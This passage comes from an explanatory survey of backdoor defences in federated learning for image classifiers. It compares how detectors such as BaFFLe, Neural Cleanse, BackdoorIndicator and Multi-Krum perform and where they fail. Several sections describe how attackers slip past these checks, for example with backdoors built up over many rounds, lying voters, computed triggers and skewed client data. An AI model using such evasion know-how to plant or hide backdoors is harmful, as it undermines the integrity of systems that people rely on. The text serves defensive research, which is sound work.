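| Comparing updates | Every client's update | Suspected clients | No |

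Clean accuracy is the simplest thing to measure, but a backdoor that affects only triggered images leaves it unchanged. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) trained two attacked CIFAR-10 models, one without a defence and one with theirs. Clean accuracy was 87.9% without the defence and 87.2% with it, but the trigger worked on 78.3% of images without the defence and 15.5% with it.

### Asking clients to test the model

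BaFFLe uses the clients' private data for testing as well as training. After each round, ten randomly chosen clients receive the new global model and a series of recent models that the server has accepted. Each client runs the models on its own labelled data and calculates, for every class $y$,

$$u_y = e_y(G_{t-1}) - e_y(G_t), \qquad v_y = w_y(G_{t-1}) - w_y(G_t)$$

where

- $G_t$ is the new model and $G_{t-1}$ is the last accepted one,
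- $e_y$ is the share of the client's images that belong to class $y$ and that the model misclassifies, and
- $w_y$ is the share that the model wrongly assigns to class $y$.

For CIFAR-10 this gives 20 numbers. The client compares them with the same numbers for earlier pairs of models and votes against the new model if they are unusually different. The server discards the model if enough clients object. Requiring five to seven votes against out of ten worked well.

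With the server voting too, and 20 earlier changes for comparison, BaFFLe caught every poisoned update on CIFAR-10. It wrongly rejected 2.9–4.3% of honest models, compared with 11.4–19.3% when the server tested alone on its own small share of the data. (Each setting included at most 15 poisoned updates, so a method that misses 18% of them would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.)

None of the voting clients had photographs with the trigger, so they were detecting the attack's side effects on ordinary images. The attack used a single enlarged update, which tends to have such effects. A backdoor that builds up over many rounds might change the model too little in any one round for clients to vote against it, and each accepted model is then used to help judge the next.

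BaFFLe's perfect detection on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, is weaker evidence than it seems. The attacker in that experiment made the model misclassify a whole class without using a trigger, and per-class accuracy would have revealed that anyway.

Hostile clients can also lie when they vote. Some honest clients misjudge the model because their data are skewed, so the vote can tolerate fewer liars than a simple majority would suggest. Andreina and colleagues estimate the limit at about three liars among ten clients. The vote also works poorly early in training, when honest updates change the error rates enough to look suspicious.

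### Reconstructing a likely trigger

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model. As *A4O* (2025) summarises it, the method computes a possible trigger for each class and reports a backdoor if one class has a much smaller trigger than the others. For example, if a ten-pixel patch makes the model classify most images as "bird", but each of the other nine classes needs a patch of 60 to 90 pixels, then "bird" is the suspected target label.

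The server could put the reconstructed patch on clean images and measure its ASR. This would show how well that patch works, but the attacker's trigger may be different. Finding a small patch also doesn't prove poisoning, since Tao and colleagues found such weaknesses in normally trained models. The method suits small patches best and probably couldn't reconstruct a trigger such as a green car.

Neural Cleanse also needs images. *BadPromptFL* (2025) gave it 500 local images and acknowledged that this does not fit federated learning. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by having clients send the parameters of image generators, which the server combines and uses to produce suspicious inputs. But it assumes that hostile clients follow the protocol, which a real attacker might not do.

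*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) tested Neural Cleanse and three other detectors outside federated learning. The signals the detectors rely on became much weaker as the ASR fell, and the detectors then classified backdoored models as clean.

### Probing with unrelated images

BackdoorIndicator needs no images from the task itself. It works as follows:

1. The server takes a few hundred unrelated images, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 model, and gives each a random label from the model's classes.
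2. It briefly trains the global model on these images and sends the model to the clients.
3. Honest training tends to make the model forget the random labels. Training on triggered images tends to preserve the ones that match the attacker's target label.
4. The server tests each returned model on the unrelated images. If accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold (95% for CIFAR-10), it rejects the client's update and takes that label to be the target.

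The idea is that triggered images and unrelated images both lie outside the ordinary data, so learning one kind helps the model retain the other.

Three measures describe how well such a detector performs:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of hostile updates that the detector flags, $FN$ the number of hostile updates it misses, $FP$ the number of honest updates it flags, and $TN$ the number of honest updates it does not flag. Counting any of these requires knowing which clients are hostile, so these too are laboratory measures.

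In the experiment with 15.5% ASR, Li and Dai report a recall of 99.2% and a false-positive rate of 15.0%. With one hostile client among ten, these rates give about 0.99 correct rejections and 1.35 wrong ones per round, so the precision is only 42%.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on CIFAR-10. Recall was still 93.0–97.5%, but the false-positive rate was 23–31%, and on EMNIST it reached 57.8%. They explain that neural networks often put unfamiliar images into an arbitrary class with high confidence, so an honest client's model can seem to have preserved the labels when it is only biased towards one class.

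In the Coward method, the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own and checks whether each client's model still has it, rather than looking for the attacker's backdoor. A hostile client tends to erase the server's backdoor by training on a different one, so the server rejects clients whose models have lost it. On CIFAR-10, recall was 99% and the false-positive rate was below 10%. The main experiments used different target labels for the server's backdoor and the attacker's. If the two labels matched, the attacker's training would probably help preserve the server's backdoor, and the test could miss the attack.

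### Flagging unusual updates

Many other detectors compare the clients' updates and reject outliers. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) notes that these methods need the full set of updates in every round. They also need honest clients to resemble each other more than they resemble the attacker, which is often not the case when the data is non-IID. In one highly skewed experiment by Li and colleagues, the hostile client's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones.

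On CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum caught 98% of hostile updates when the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ was 0.9, but 2% when it was 0.3. FLAME's detection rate fell from 97% to 5%. FoolsGold, which flags updates that are too similar, caught all hostile updates on CIFAR-10 when 30% of clients were hostile and shared one goal, but 37.5% when those clients had different triggers and target labels.

A detector that misses hostile updates and rejects honest ones can be worse than no detector. In Li and Dai's test with edge-case images, FLAME rejected none of the hostile updates but about 44% of the honest ones. With one hostile client among ten, this leaves five honest updates on average, so the hostile client's weight rises from a tenth to a sixth. The attack success rate was 87.8% with FLAME and 49.4% without a defence.

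Subramanian and colleagues tested several detectors against an attack they had designed to evade their own defence. The attack success rate was 99.67% with Multi-Krum, 32.84% with FLAME and 1.53% with their defence. Their defence combines 22 features of each update with a record of the client's past behaviour, so it needs individual updates and stable client identifiers, but not clean data.

### Catching clients and stopping the backdoor

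It seems natural to judge a detector by how many hostile clients it catches, but this can be a poor guide to whether the backdoor works. In BackFed, Dao and colleagues told Multi-Krum how many updates were hostile in each round, which a real server would not know. It then rejected exactly that number. Every hostile update it missed therefore meant one honest update wrongly rejected, which is why precision and recall are equal:

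| Attack | Precision and recall | ASR with plain averaging | ASR with Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 83.0% | 58.2% | 12.2% |
| Distributed pattern (DBA) | 83.7% | 37.8% | 3.4% |
| Edge-case images | 83.5% | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| A3FL (computed trigger) | 84.5% | 96.9% | 60.5% |
| IBA (computed trigger) | 81.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Detection was almost equally good against all five attacks, yet the attack success rate ranged from 3.4% to 100%. The paper says that computed triggers reduced every detector's precision and recall to near-random or ineffective levels, but the Multi-Krum figures show no such drop.

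The server selected a hostile client about 300 times in 300 rounds, so Multi-Krum accepted roughly 50 to 55 hostile updates in both the fixed-pattern and IBA experiments. The two experiments' results differ at least partly because IBA's trigger already worked on many images before any poisoning, which no detector of hostile updates can prevent.

BackdoorIndicator had a recall of 99.3% and a precision of 13.5% against IBA in the same benchmark, and the ASR was again 100%. In rounds with at least one hostile client, about 15% of the selected clients are hostile on average, so a detector that rejected every client would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. BackdoorIndicator therefore seems to have rejected nearly every client, which can't be seen from recall alone.

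A defense can also miss most hostile updates and still reduce the attack's success. In one of Li and Dai's experiments with an attack early in training, BackdoorIndicator caught 44% of hostile updates, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 78.9% to 26.1%. The missed updates apparently weren't enough to establish the backdoor in a model that was still changing quickly.

Li and colleagues report a case where BackdoorIndicator caught 94% of hostile updates but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.3%. The true rate is probably about 28%, because they seem to have included images from the target class when measuring ASR. With their best defences, the ASR is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which matches the target class's share of each test set.

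### Low success rates and other triggers

A low ASR on a finite test does not prove that a backdoor is absent, as Riaz and Yu argue.

A test with one trigger also says nothing about unrelated triggers. Suppose the toy classifier from earlier has two trigger features:

$$\text{score} = a \cdot s + b_1 t_1 + b_2 t_2$$

Clean images have $t_1 = t_2 = 0$, and images with the first trigger have $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$. Neither kind of image gives any information about $b_2$. The model could have a clean accuracy of 100% and an ASR of zero for the first trigger, and still classify every car with the second trigger as a bird.

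Trying every possible trigger is not practical. A 5-by-5 square of black or white pixels has about 34 million possible patterns and fits in 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, which makes about 26 billion triggers. A tester would not need to try them all, because similar patterns can set off the same backdoor. But this count leaves out other sizes, colours and shapes, and objects such as sunglasses.

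A falling ASR for a known trigger can be a sign of a new backdoor. Outside federated learning, Li and colleagues planted one backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model and then a second with a different trigger and target label. The first trigger's ASR fell steadily as the model learned the second backdoor, and faster than under ordinary training. A tester who knew only the first trigger would have thought the model was recovering.
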